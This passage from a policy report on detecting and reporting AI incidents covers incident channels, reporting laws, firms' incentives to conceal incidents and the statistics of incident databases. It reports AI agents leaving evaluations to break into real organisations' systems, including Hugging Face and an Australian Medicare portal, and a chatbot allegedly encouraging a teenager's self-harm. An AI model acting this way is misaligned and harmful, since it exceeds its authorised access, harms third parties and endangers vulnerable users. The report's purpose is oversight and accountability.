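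Only one of the four Australian cases is clearly an incident under the worked definition. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to get past access controls and failed, which makes it a near miss. The other two are harder to grade. Marles described what happened on these three sites as "entirely normal" and said that the agents had accessed only public information. But OpenAI says that a New South Wales crime-statistics system returned configuration data and operational logs, and that it is unclear whether some of the information taken from a Victorian health system should have been accessible. Whether these two cases count as incidents depends on what the systems' owners permitted, which can't be determined from OpenAI's logs alone.

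A search of old logs can cover a huge amount of activity and find incidents that left no visible damage. OpenAI's review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to the tabled documents. But someone has to decide to search and know what to look for. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make its search more sensitive to the types of behaviour that occurred in the Hugging Face incident. A search tuned this way is likely to find similar intrusions but could easily miss an agent that caused harm by quietly falsifying a result.

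### Anthropic's disclosure, a press report and a lawsuit

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations, beginning in April. It had apparently found the breaches by reviewing old runs. The public therefore did not learn of the earliest breach for at least three months.

The press reported Google's case before the company confirmed it in September. During a cybersecurity test in May, Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article from bzh.life. The article says this is considered the first known case of an AI system leaving a controlled test and entering real systems on its own, but Anthropic's earliest breach was in April. Claims that an incident was "the first" should be treated with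 caution while companies are still searching their records.

None of these intrusions directly harmed a consumer, and consumer harms tend to surface differently. In April 2025 a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and they sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days after his death. They allege that the chatbot had encouraged him and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility. The parents could bring the case because they had the conversations and knew what followed. A family that could not unlock the phone, or did not think to look, would probably never have suspected a chatbot.

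### Comparing the channels

The table sorts the cases by the channel that first revealed them. The lags run from the start of the attack or, in the Raine case, from the death.

| Channel | Case | Date | Developer knew | Authorities or public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July at the latest (5 days), by Hugging Face |
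| Search of old logs | OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (54 days) | Government 10 September (83 days); public 24 September (97 days) |
| Search of old logs, apparently | Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July at the latest (3 to 4 months after the first) |
| Press | Google's model enters three companies | May 2026 | By September | September at the latest (3 to 5 months) |
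| Court | Death of Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | By 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 at the latest (137 days) |
| Live monitoring | None | | | |
| Statutory report | None | | | |

The victim's report was by far the fastest, partly because Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to publish. But Hugging Face was also a technology company, and the attack on it was conspicuous. Services Australia, by contrast, was running an old statistics portal, and a single agent took a few files from it. Victims are probably a good source of reports only when the attack is conspicuous and they have capable security staff. The victims of the biased hiring tool would have had no logs at all.

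The empty row for live monitoring is harder to interpret. OpenAI's alerts in June and July show that monitoring can detect an escape without anyone recognising what it means. But when monitoring works well, staff may stop an agent before it reaches anyone else's system, and the company may have no reason to publish this internal near miss. Live monitoring could therefore look useless in a table of known incidents even if it prevented many others.

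No case first came to light through a statutory report. That is unsurprising in Australia, where OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government has since promised to make such reports compulsory. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but Hugging Face had made it public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

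The rows are also not independent, because one victim's alertness may account for at least two of the five cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a search it started only because the Hugging Face attack had been traced to its agents. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the Australian government might never have learned that its portal had been breached.

The dates of disclosure also give a misleading picture of the trend. One of the four sets of intrusions began in each month from April to July, but all four became public from mid-July onward, so plotting them by disclosure date would show a sudden wave. The problem may have begun earlier than April, because Kwon said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, and it could find older incidents.

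### What the known cases leave out

The table includes only incidents that somebody found, so it cannot show which channel misses the most. Suppose searches of old logs turned up two sets of breaches. The table would look the same whether there were three sets to find or two hundred. Comparing how much the channels miss would require an independent estimate of how many incidents occurred, including undetected ones.

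The total appears to be considerably higher. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. In September OpenAI revealed six other instances of misaligned behaviour by its agents. Many of these may be less serious than an intrusion, and some would not meet the definition used here. But they came from companies examining their own systems, which suggests that the number of known cases depends heavily on how hard anyone looks.

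All four sets of intrusions happened during developers' own tests, where the developer ran the agent and could keep the full record. None came from a client firm using a model through an API or from a downloaded model on a private machine. That doesn't mean agents behave better in those settings. If the haulage firm's accounts agent had broken into the supplier's billing system under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI could have searched billions of its own test runs and found no trace of it.

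## Who must report an incident, and what makes them do it?

By December 2026 the EU and a few American states had laws that require reports of serious AI incidents. These laws apply almost entirely to the companies that build AI systems. The firms and private individuals who use the systems have very few reporting duties, although they are often best placed to notice the damage.

### The duties in December 2026

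Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. It must report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. The report is due within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs longer to investigate can send an incomplete report first.

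It is doubtful whether anyone has to comply with Article 73 yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and Digital Policy Alert's legal tracker, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, lists serious-incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part. Until it applies, there are arguably no high-risk systems in law, and therefore no providers with a duty to report. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, and a regulator could disagree.

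On this reading, the company that sells the biased hiring tool has no duty to report before 2 December 2027, and may have none after that. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market by that date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but a private firm could keep using an old tool indefinitely.

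The Omnibus also postponed a less familiar duty in Article 26, which requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider and the regulator. This duty is the main legal route by which the company that built the system would learn of harm inside a client firm.

Many countries weren't ready to receive reports anyway. Only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities in June 2026, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can't begin in a country until its authorities are set up.

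The rules for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule, according to National Law Review. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Those that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model and, according to Orrick, will receive the incident reports about them.

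California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Discovery may come months after the incident, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the normal limit as 15 days "of the incident". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill text from the California Legislature.

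New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours to report an incident, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; probably nobody before December 2027 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Each member state sets it |
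| EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

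Most private deployments fall outside all four. The haulage firm whose accounts agent entered a supplier's billing system could legally say nothing, unless a different law applied, such as the EU's 72-hour rule for breaches of personal data. A developer that publishes its model's weights may have a duty to report in California, but it would usually not hear about an incident on someone else's machine. Harm to one chatbot user is far below the American thresholds.

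Reporting rules leave a gap for developers' own tests, particularly in Europe. The amended AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It does cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to have been written for planned trials. A regulator would be stretching it to argue that a sealed test becomes a real-world one when an agent reaches a live server.

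### Proposals to widen the duties

California's government published recommendations called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). They would cut the 15-day reporting limit to 48 hours and widen the range of reportable incidents (CalMatters) to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack (L.A. Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). Campaigners for stricter rules had asked for this (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations aren't binding, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination or harm to users' mental health.

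The Medicare breach suggests what a shorter deadline could achieve. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. If the breach had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, and a 48-hour deadline by 14 August. But a report to California's emergency office would not have told Services Australia that an intruder had been inside its portal, so a law would also need to make developers notify the victim.

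In Congress, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper. Dangerous activity includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, so the bill would cover many near misses that SB 53 leaves out. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. Moran's announcement mentions no penalty for failing to report.

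The Australian government plans to create a regulator alongside the compulsory reporting that it promised after the Medicare breach.

These proposals would make developers report more events, and sooner. They would do much less to increase reporting of incidents inside client firms, where the developer may have no records.

### Why a firm might stay silent

Some firms will obey a reporting law because it is the law, or because they want regulators to trust them. Others will compare the costs. Suppose a firm discovers a serious incident that no outsider knows about. If the incident becomes public, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the firm $10 million. Preparing a report and answering the regulator's questions will cost another $0.5 million.

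If a report makes the incident public, reporting costs $10.5 million. A firm that says nothing pays only if somebody finds out, but it then pays a fine for concealment on top of the $10 million. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice only if:

chance of discovery × ($10 million + fine) > $10.5 million

With a fine of $1 million, the maximum in California, the firm would report only if it thought discovery was more than 95% likely. The less likely discovery is, the larger the fine has to be:

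| Chance of discovery | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.7 million |
| 50% | $11 million |
| 20% | $42.5 million |
| 5% | $200 million |

If an unreported incident has a 5% chance of being discovered, raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million increases the expected cost of not reporting from $0.55 million to $1 million. That $1 million is still less than a tenth of the cost of reporting.

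The numbers are invented, but developers have reason to fear lawsuits. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, the L.A. Times reports. Any other developer with an undisclosed incident could reasonably conclude that disclosing it would be expensive.

The calculation leaves out several things. A cover-up can damage a firm's reputation more than the incident itself, which makes silence riskier. But the managers who decide to say nothing may have left by the time anyone finds out.

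Firms have the least incentive to report incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover, which are the ones a regulator most needs them to report. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its systems, so OpenAI could have gained little by hiding its part once it knew. Outsiders have almost no chance of discovering the bias in the hiring tool, so a firm that found it could expect to go unpunished if it stayed silent.

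Another problem with deadlines that start at discovery is that firms can avoid them by not looking for incidents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a firm's old logs contain an incident like the one above, and searching them costs $0.2 million. A firm that searches and reports whatever it finds should expect to pay $0.2 million + 10% × $10.5 million = $1.25 million. A firm that doesn't search pays only if there is an incident and an outsider finds it, and even then it pays no fine for concealment because it didn't know about the incident. If the chance that an outsider finds it is 5%, the firm should expect to pay 10% × 5% × $10 million = $50,000.

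A larger fine does not change that $50,000. It may even discourage searching, because it makes knowing about an incident riskier. Deleting logs early is attractive for the same reason.

Firms have other reasons to look for incidents, such as fixing a fault before it causes more damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed old runs in 2026, although no law specifically required it. But OpenAI began its review only after the Hugging Face attack, and a firm that has had no such scare might never begin one.

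One remedy is to require firms to look for incidents. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems through "post-market monitoring", in which the provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use to see whether it needs correcting. Another is to count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful firm would have noticed the incident, a standard lawyers call constructive knowledge. A regulator would have to show what such a firm would have noticed, which is difficult if the logs are gone, so the rule would work best alongside a minimum retention period for logs.

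### How much people report in other fields

Reporting rates vary widely in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that people reported 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), even though reporting was voluntary. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

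Bird strikes are among the easiest incidents to report because the crew often hears them, mechanics may find the remains, and nobody blames the pilot. An AI incident with a visible victim and no obvious culprit might be nearly as easy to report, but few of the incidents of 2026 fit that description.

Doctors report adverse drug reactions far less often. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. A doctor has to suspect the medicine and then find time to fill in a form, usually for no personal benefit. The invented detection chain at the start of this report also ended with 6% of cases reported, so its assumptions were not unusually pessimistic.

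Hospital staff often fail to report because they don't recognise an event as reportable. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's inspector general compared hospitals' incident reports with harms that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' records. Staff had not reported 86% of the harms. For 62% of all the harms, they had not considered the event reportable. A 2025 follow-up found that hospitals still failed to capture half of such events, though differences between the studies may explain some of the improvement.

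For that 62%, staff would have needed a clear case definition and examples of what to report. Fines would not have helped much. The on-call staff at OpenAI who assumed a security alert was part of a hacking test were in much the same position as a nurse who assumes a patient's fall is part of old age.

The closest evidence about AI comes from medical devices. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for roughly 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the system was inadequate for assessing the devices' safety. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices may be safe, but the reports can't establish this. If a program that reads scans misses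 a tumour, for example, the radiologist sees an apparently healthy patient and has nothing to report.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Pilots have more reason to hide their own mistakes than a bird strike, because they could lose their licence if they admit a mistake. The United States has dealt with this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which runs the system but does not enforce aviation law. NASA's analysts remove her name and other identifying details before they share what happened. The FAA may not use the report to punish her unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

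The FAA may still learn about the mistake another way, such as from radar records. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within 10 days, the mistake was unintentional and she has had no other violation in the previous five years. This limited immunity works like insurance, so she has a reason to report even if she thinks the FAA will probably never find out.

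Confidentiality would also reduce the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile. If the report stays secret, the firm suffers the $10 million loss only if an outsider discovers the incident, whether or not the firm reports it. The firm then saves money by reporting whenever the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the $0.5 million cost of the report. At a 5% chance of discovery, the fine must exceed $10 million, compared with $200 million without confidentiality.

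Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and healthcare. They found that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding someone accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to a regulator that will fine them. They suggest that pursuing both goals may require separate systems, and point out that the FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. But they deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting and classified the systems' designs without measuring how many incidents each one caught, so their comparison is better evidence of how regulators build these systems than of which ones work.

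Aviation's method would need some changes for AI. A report with the name removed could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but very few companies could run a hacking test with 1,200 agents, so removing the company's name would hide very little. Confidentiality would work better for the many thousands of firms that use AI models. Unlike pilots, who share the danger with their passengers, managers at an AI developer are usually not in danger themselves, so they have less personal reason to want the problem fixed.

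### What would make silence harder

A mandatory duty to report is worth having because, without one, silence is often legal and a company's lawyers have good reason to recommend it. The duty has weaknesses, since a dishonest firm can easily ignore it and a cautious one may overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. Triggers that staff can observe, such as an agent gaining administrator rights, would cause fewer arguments than triggers that require a judgement about catastrophic risk. The main drawback of a shorter deadline is a less reliable first report, which both Article 73 and Moran's bill address by letting a developer complete the report later.

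Developers can't report incidents that only users know about. California's 2025 expert report therefore recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. User reports would help with chatbots, where the user may be the only person who knows what happened after a conversation. They would help much less with the hiring tool, because rejected applicants don't know that there is anything to report.

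Confidential reporting puts victims at a disadvantage, because they can't sue over a harm that only the regulator knows about. The usual remedy is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that a court can still order the firm to hand over its logs. This only partly solves the problem, since a job applicant who has never heard of the firm's hiring tool won't go to court over it. A law could make firms notify any victims they can identify, but that would bring back some of the disincentive to report that confidentiality was supposed to remove.

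Immunity is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot, because a developer that saved money on monitoring and then reported the resulting breach would profit from its own carelessness. Legislators could deny immunity for reckless conduct, as aviation does for deliberate violations, or protect the employee who reports but not the employer.

A no-fault compensation scheme would go further. New Zealand pays people for accidental injuries without making them prove negligence, and in return largely bars them from suing for damages. With a similar fund for AI, firms would risk much less by reporting incidents. The fund would also weaken their reason to prevent harm, unless firms with worse records paid more into it. It would suit physical injuries better than stolen data or a lost job, which are harder to price.

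Whistleblowers make discovery more likely even without inspections. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden incident and each has a 2% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one tells would rise to about 64%, and the fine needed in the earlier example would fall from about $22 million to about $6 million. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and if they are frightened, none of them may report.

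Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves managing the most serious risks, and the November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has no such protection. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for its own whistleblowing policy, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

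Companies worry that employees will leak trade secrets or make false accusations. A law can limit both risks by protecting only people who have reasonable grounds for their report and who take it to a regulator instead of the press. More basically, these protections only help if somebody knows about the incident. At the haulage firm, the agent logged in to the supplier's system at 3 a.m., and perhaps no employee ever read its log.

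A random audit can find incidents that nobody at the firm knows about. Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of firms each year, and an inspection finds a given incident 80% of the time, which adds an 8% chance of discovery. Combined with the original 5%, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or about 13%, and the fine needed falls from $200 million to about $73 million. Auditors could also check whether a firm keeps usable logs and searches them, which would make deliberate ignorance riskier.

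Useful audits depend on auditors being independent of the companies they inspect. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies because they want to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. The November recommendations suggest that state officials could assign auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. Licensed auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News.

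Firms may also object that inspectors will see confidential data, and that most inspections will find nothing. Inspections that find nothing still deter concealment if firms can't predict who will be inspected next. A regulator could probably afford to inspect every developer of a leading model each year, but not the tens of thousands of firms that use those models, so it would have to inspect a sample of them.

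## What can be learned from counting reports?

Until regulators inspect firms at random, most figures about AI incidents will come from voluntary reports. Two public databases collect such reports, and their totals are rising. This does not establish that AI is becoming more dangerous, because totals can also rise when more people use AI or journalists take more interest in it. Drug regulators have the same problem but still get useful warnings from incomplete reports, mostly by comparing them with one another.

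### How the two main databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to submit news articles about incidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct incident and group it with other articles about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Its contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

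The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is mostly automatic. A news-tracking service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It groups articles within a four-day window, so if a newspaper reports a death in March and a lawsuit over it in August, the monitor may record two incidents.

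Duplicates can greatly inflate a count of reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

The AIID has the opposite problem, because a single entry can cover thousands of people. Matching entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. But when the researchers had a language model estimate the number of harms in each entry, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that increase, one about a statistic OpenAI published and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Anyone who cites a trend from this database therefore has to say whether they are counting entries or harms.

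Both databases rely on news reports, so they over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers. The biased hiring tool would probably never appear in either. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. This works best when the lists are independent, but these two draw on many of the same articles.

### Why a count is not a rate

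The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a type of AI system 10 million times in one year, and one use in 10,000 causes harm. That makes 1,000 harms, and if 2% of them reach a database, it gains 20 entries. The next year there are 30 million uses, but only one in 20,000 causes harm, which makes 1,500 harms. Journalists have become more interested, so 4% of the harms reach the database, and it gains 60 entries. The count has tripled even though each use is half as likely to cause harm. Someone who knew only the count could not tell whether the system had become safer or three times as dangerous.

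Incident rates also depend on the unit of use. If a new agent needs only one request for a task that used to take ten, incidents per request could rise tenfold with no change in incidents per task. Miles driven are an obvious unit for cars, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI agents.

### Checking news reports against compulsory ones

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI for which researchers can check news-based records against a better source. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the AIID against the collision reports. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, co-wrote the paper, so hostility to the database is unlikely to explain the unflattering results.

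The AIID contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. In the period also covered by the state's data, it recorded up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. The researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in case the press was slow to report collisions. The highest correlation, at a delay of two months, was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

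They then used a fixed rule, based on the level of incidents and the recent trend, to sort each month into one of six phases modelled on those of an epidemic. The phases range from no recorded incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare incidents that safety measures keep under control. The two sets of records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Researchers often summarise this kind of comparison with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. Two weather forecasters who each predict rain on 90% of days, without looking at the sky, will agree on 82% of days. That sounds impressive, but their kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give 1. For the self-driving data:

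kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

So someone who used the news record to work out the phase would have done barely better than guessing.

The paper reports a comparison covering 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. The percentages fit the larger number, since 13 matching months out of 85 is 15.3%, and no whole number out of 74 gives that result. The comparison may have begun in February 2018, or it may have run until January 2026, 11 months after the AIID data ended. If the analysis treated those 11 months as free of incidents, it added 11 automatic mismatches. Without them, agreement would be 13 out of 74, or 17.6%, which is still poor.

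The low agreement is also partly due to the test's design. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rule classified those months as "no evidenced occurrence". California had no such months, so these 46 could never match. Of the remaining 39 months, 13 matched. The test is therefore good evidence that the news record is too sparse for this method, but weaker evidence about how well the method would work with a fuller news record.

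The two sources also don't count the same thing. California's reports cover only that state but include minor bumps. The AIID series covers other states and includes Tesla cars with a human supervising, and even a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. A stricter case definition might have improved the correlation.

Even so, there is one clear example of news coverage being misleading. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The average level of incidents in the AIID was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage.

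Mileage data can show whether a rise in incident reports reflects greater danger or just more driving. Federal records contain 537 incidents involving automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Over the same period, the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an estimate scaled up from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two figures for its share of the industry (49% and 68%). Using either figure alone would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

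### Can experts get more out of the same reports?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone are not enough and that experts should interpret the news reports. They demonstrate this on the self-driving data, leaving out the Tesla cases and concentrating on California. They assumed that companies do not make their cars more dangerous over time, so that the number of incidents mainly follows the number of miles driven. They then chose three events that would have changed how much driving took place: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023.

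This is a sensible way to read the reports, because an expert knows that Cruise took its cars off the road, whereas a program that counts articles detects only a burst of coverage. In a summary presented at a machine-learning conference, Abraham and colleagues write that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

But nobody tested that judgement independently. The paper mentions a panel of experts, but its authors did the reading it describes. They avoided the companies' safety reports for this exercise, but they had already analysed California's collision data for the same paper, so they could have known which dates to look for.

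The match is also loose. The nearest breaks that their algorithm found in the state's data were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the Cruise events. The same algorithm, applied only to the AIID, found three breaks, two of which fell in the same months as breaks in the state's data. The authors argue that their own dates matter more for policy, which may be true, but the experts' dates did not clearly match the state's data better than the algorithm's did.

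The method assumes that cars don't become more dangerous, so it can detect changes in the amount of driving but not in the danger per mile, as the authors acknowledge. This assumption is a bigger problem for other kinds of AI, because a new chatbot or agent can behave quite differently from the version it replaces, and a regulator would want to detect such changes.

A fair and relatively inexpensive test would be to have several experts who had never seen the California data read the news reports and write down the dates when they thought something changed. Researchers could then compare those dates with the state's records and with dates an algorithm chose from the same reports.

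### Asking a question that has a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate harm from use by making analysts state both in advance. Their questions have four parts, which they call SORT:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period to count it in

One such question is "Among firms that give an AI agent access to their accounts (subject and opportunity), how many had an agent enter another organisation's system without permission (risk event) in 2026 (timeframe)?" The subject and opportunity define the denominator, so an analyst must count how many firms give agents this access as well as counting break-ins.

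The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using direct measurements if possible and otherwise indirect evidence or expert opinion. If the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. The researchers followed similar advice when they studied AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. They declined to give a trend, partly because nobody has a reliable count of failed attacks.

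In their main example, they estimated the number of conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled that number up to cover all chatbots, and then scaled it down to the United States. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied OpenAI's figures for how often its models respond badly to difficult conversations of this kind.

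By this estimate, relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful ones rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Although more people received harmful answers, a relevant conversation was only about 0.57 times as likely to contain one in 2025 as in 2024 (1.7 / 3). The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the error doesn't change the conclusion.

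The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on the assumed share of bad responses. The researchers put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, taking the figures from OpenAI's tests of its own models. For each month, they multiplied the share by the number of relevant conversations. Using 0.3% instead of 0.15% to estimate that number would have doubled both totals and left the 0.57 unchanged.

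OpenAI measured them on conversations it described as "challenging". Ordinary conversations about self-harm may go better, in which case 4 million is too high. The estimate also counts bad answers, not injuries, and nobody knows how many of these users went on to hurt themselves.

The researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots because they found no equivalent data for them. Suppose instead that other companies handled 40% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all, so that 60% of their responses were still bad. The overall share of bad responses would then be 44% instead of 33%, and harm per conversation would still have fallen, but only to about 0.73 of its former level.

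Other assumptions give a less favorable result. Some companion apps, which let users talk to an invented character, are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever the user says. Suppose that chatbots other than ChatGPT gave bad responses 90% of the time in both years, and that their users were four times as likely as ChatGPT users to talk about self-harm. If these chatbots' share of all users rose from 25% to 40%, harm per conversation would have fallen by only about 3%. These numbers are invented but not absurd, and OpenAI's data can't rule them out.

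Mengesha and colleagues say that their confidence is only medium. Their model gives a 58.6% weight to rising use with falling harm per use, 9.8% to a rise in both, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". But the model treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although both estimates depend on the same user numbers, so it counts some errors that would cancel out. The estimate is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT improved by OpenAI's own measure, but weak evidence about chatbots in general, because the model provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's figures apply to other companies.

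### Finding signals without a denominator

Drug regulators often don't know how many patients have taken a medicine, so they can't calculate how often it causes a reaction. Instead, they compare the share of reports that mention the reaction across different drugs. If 6% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, and only 1% of the reports about other drugs do, the drug deserves a closer look. The ratio of these two percentages, in this case 6, is called the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

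It would work in the same way for AI. Suppose a regulator receives these reports from chatbot users:

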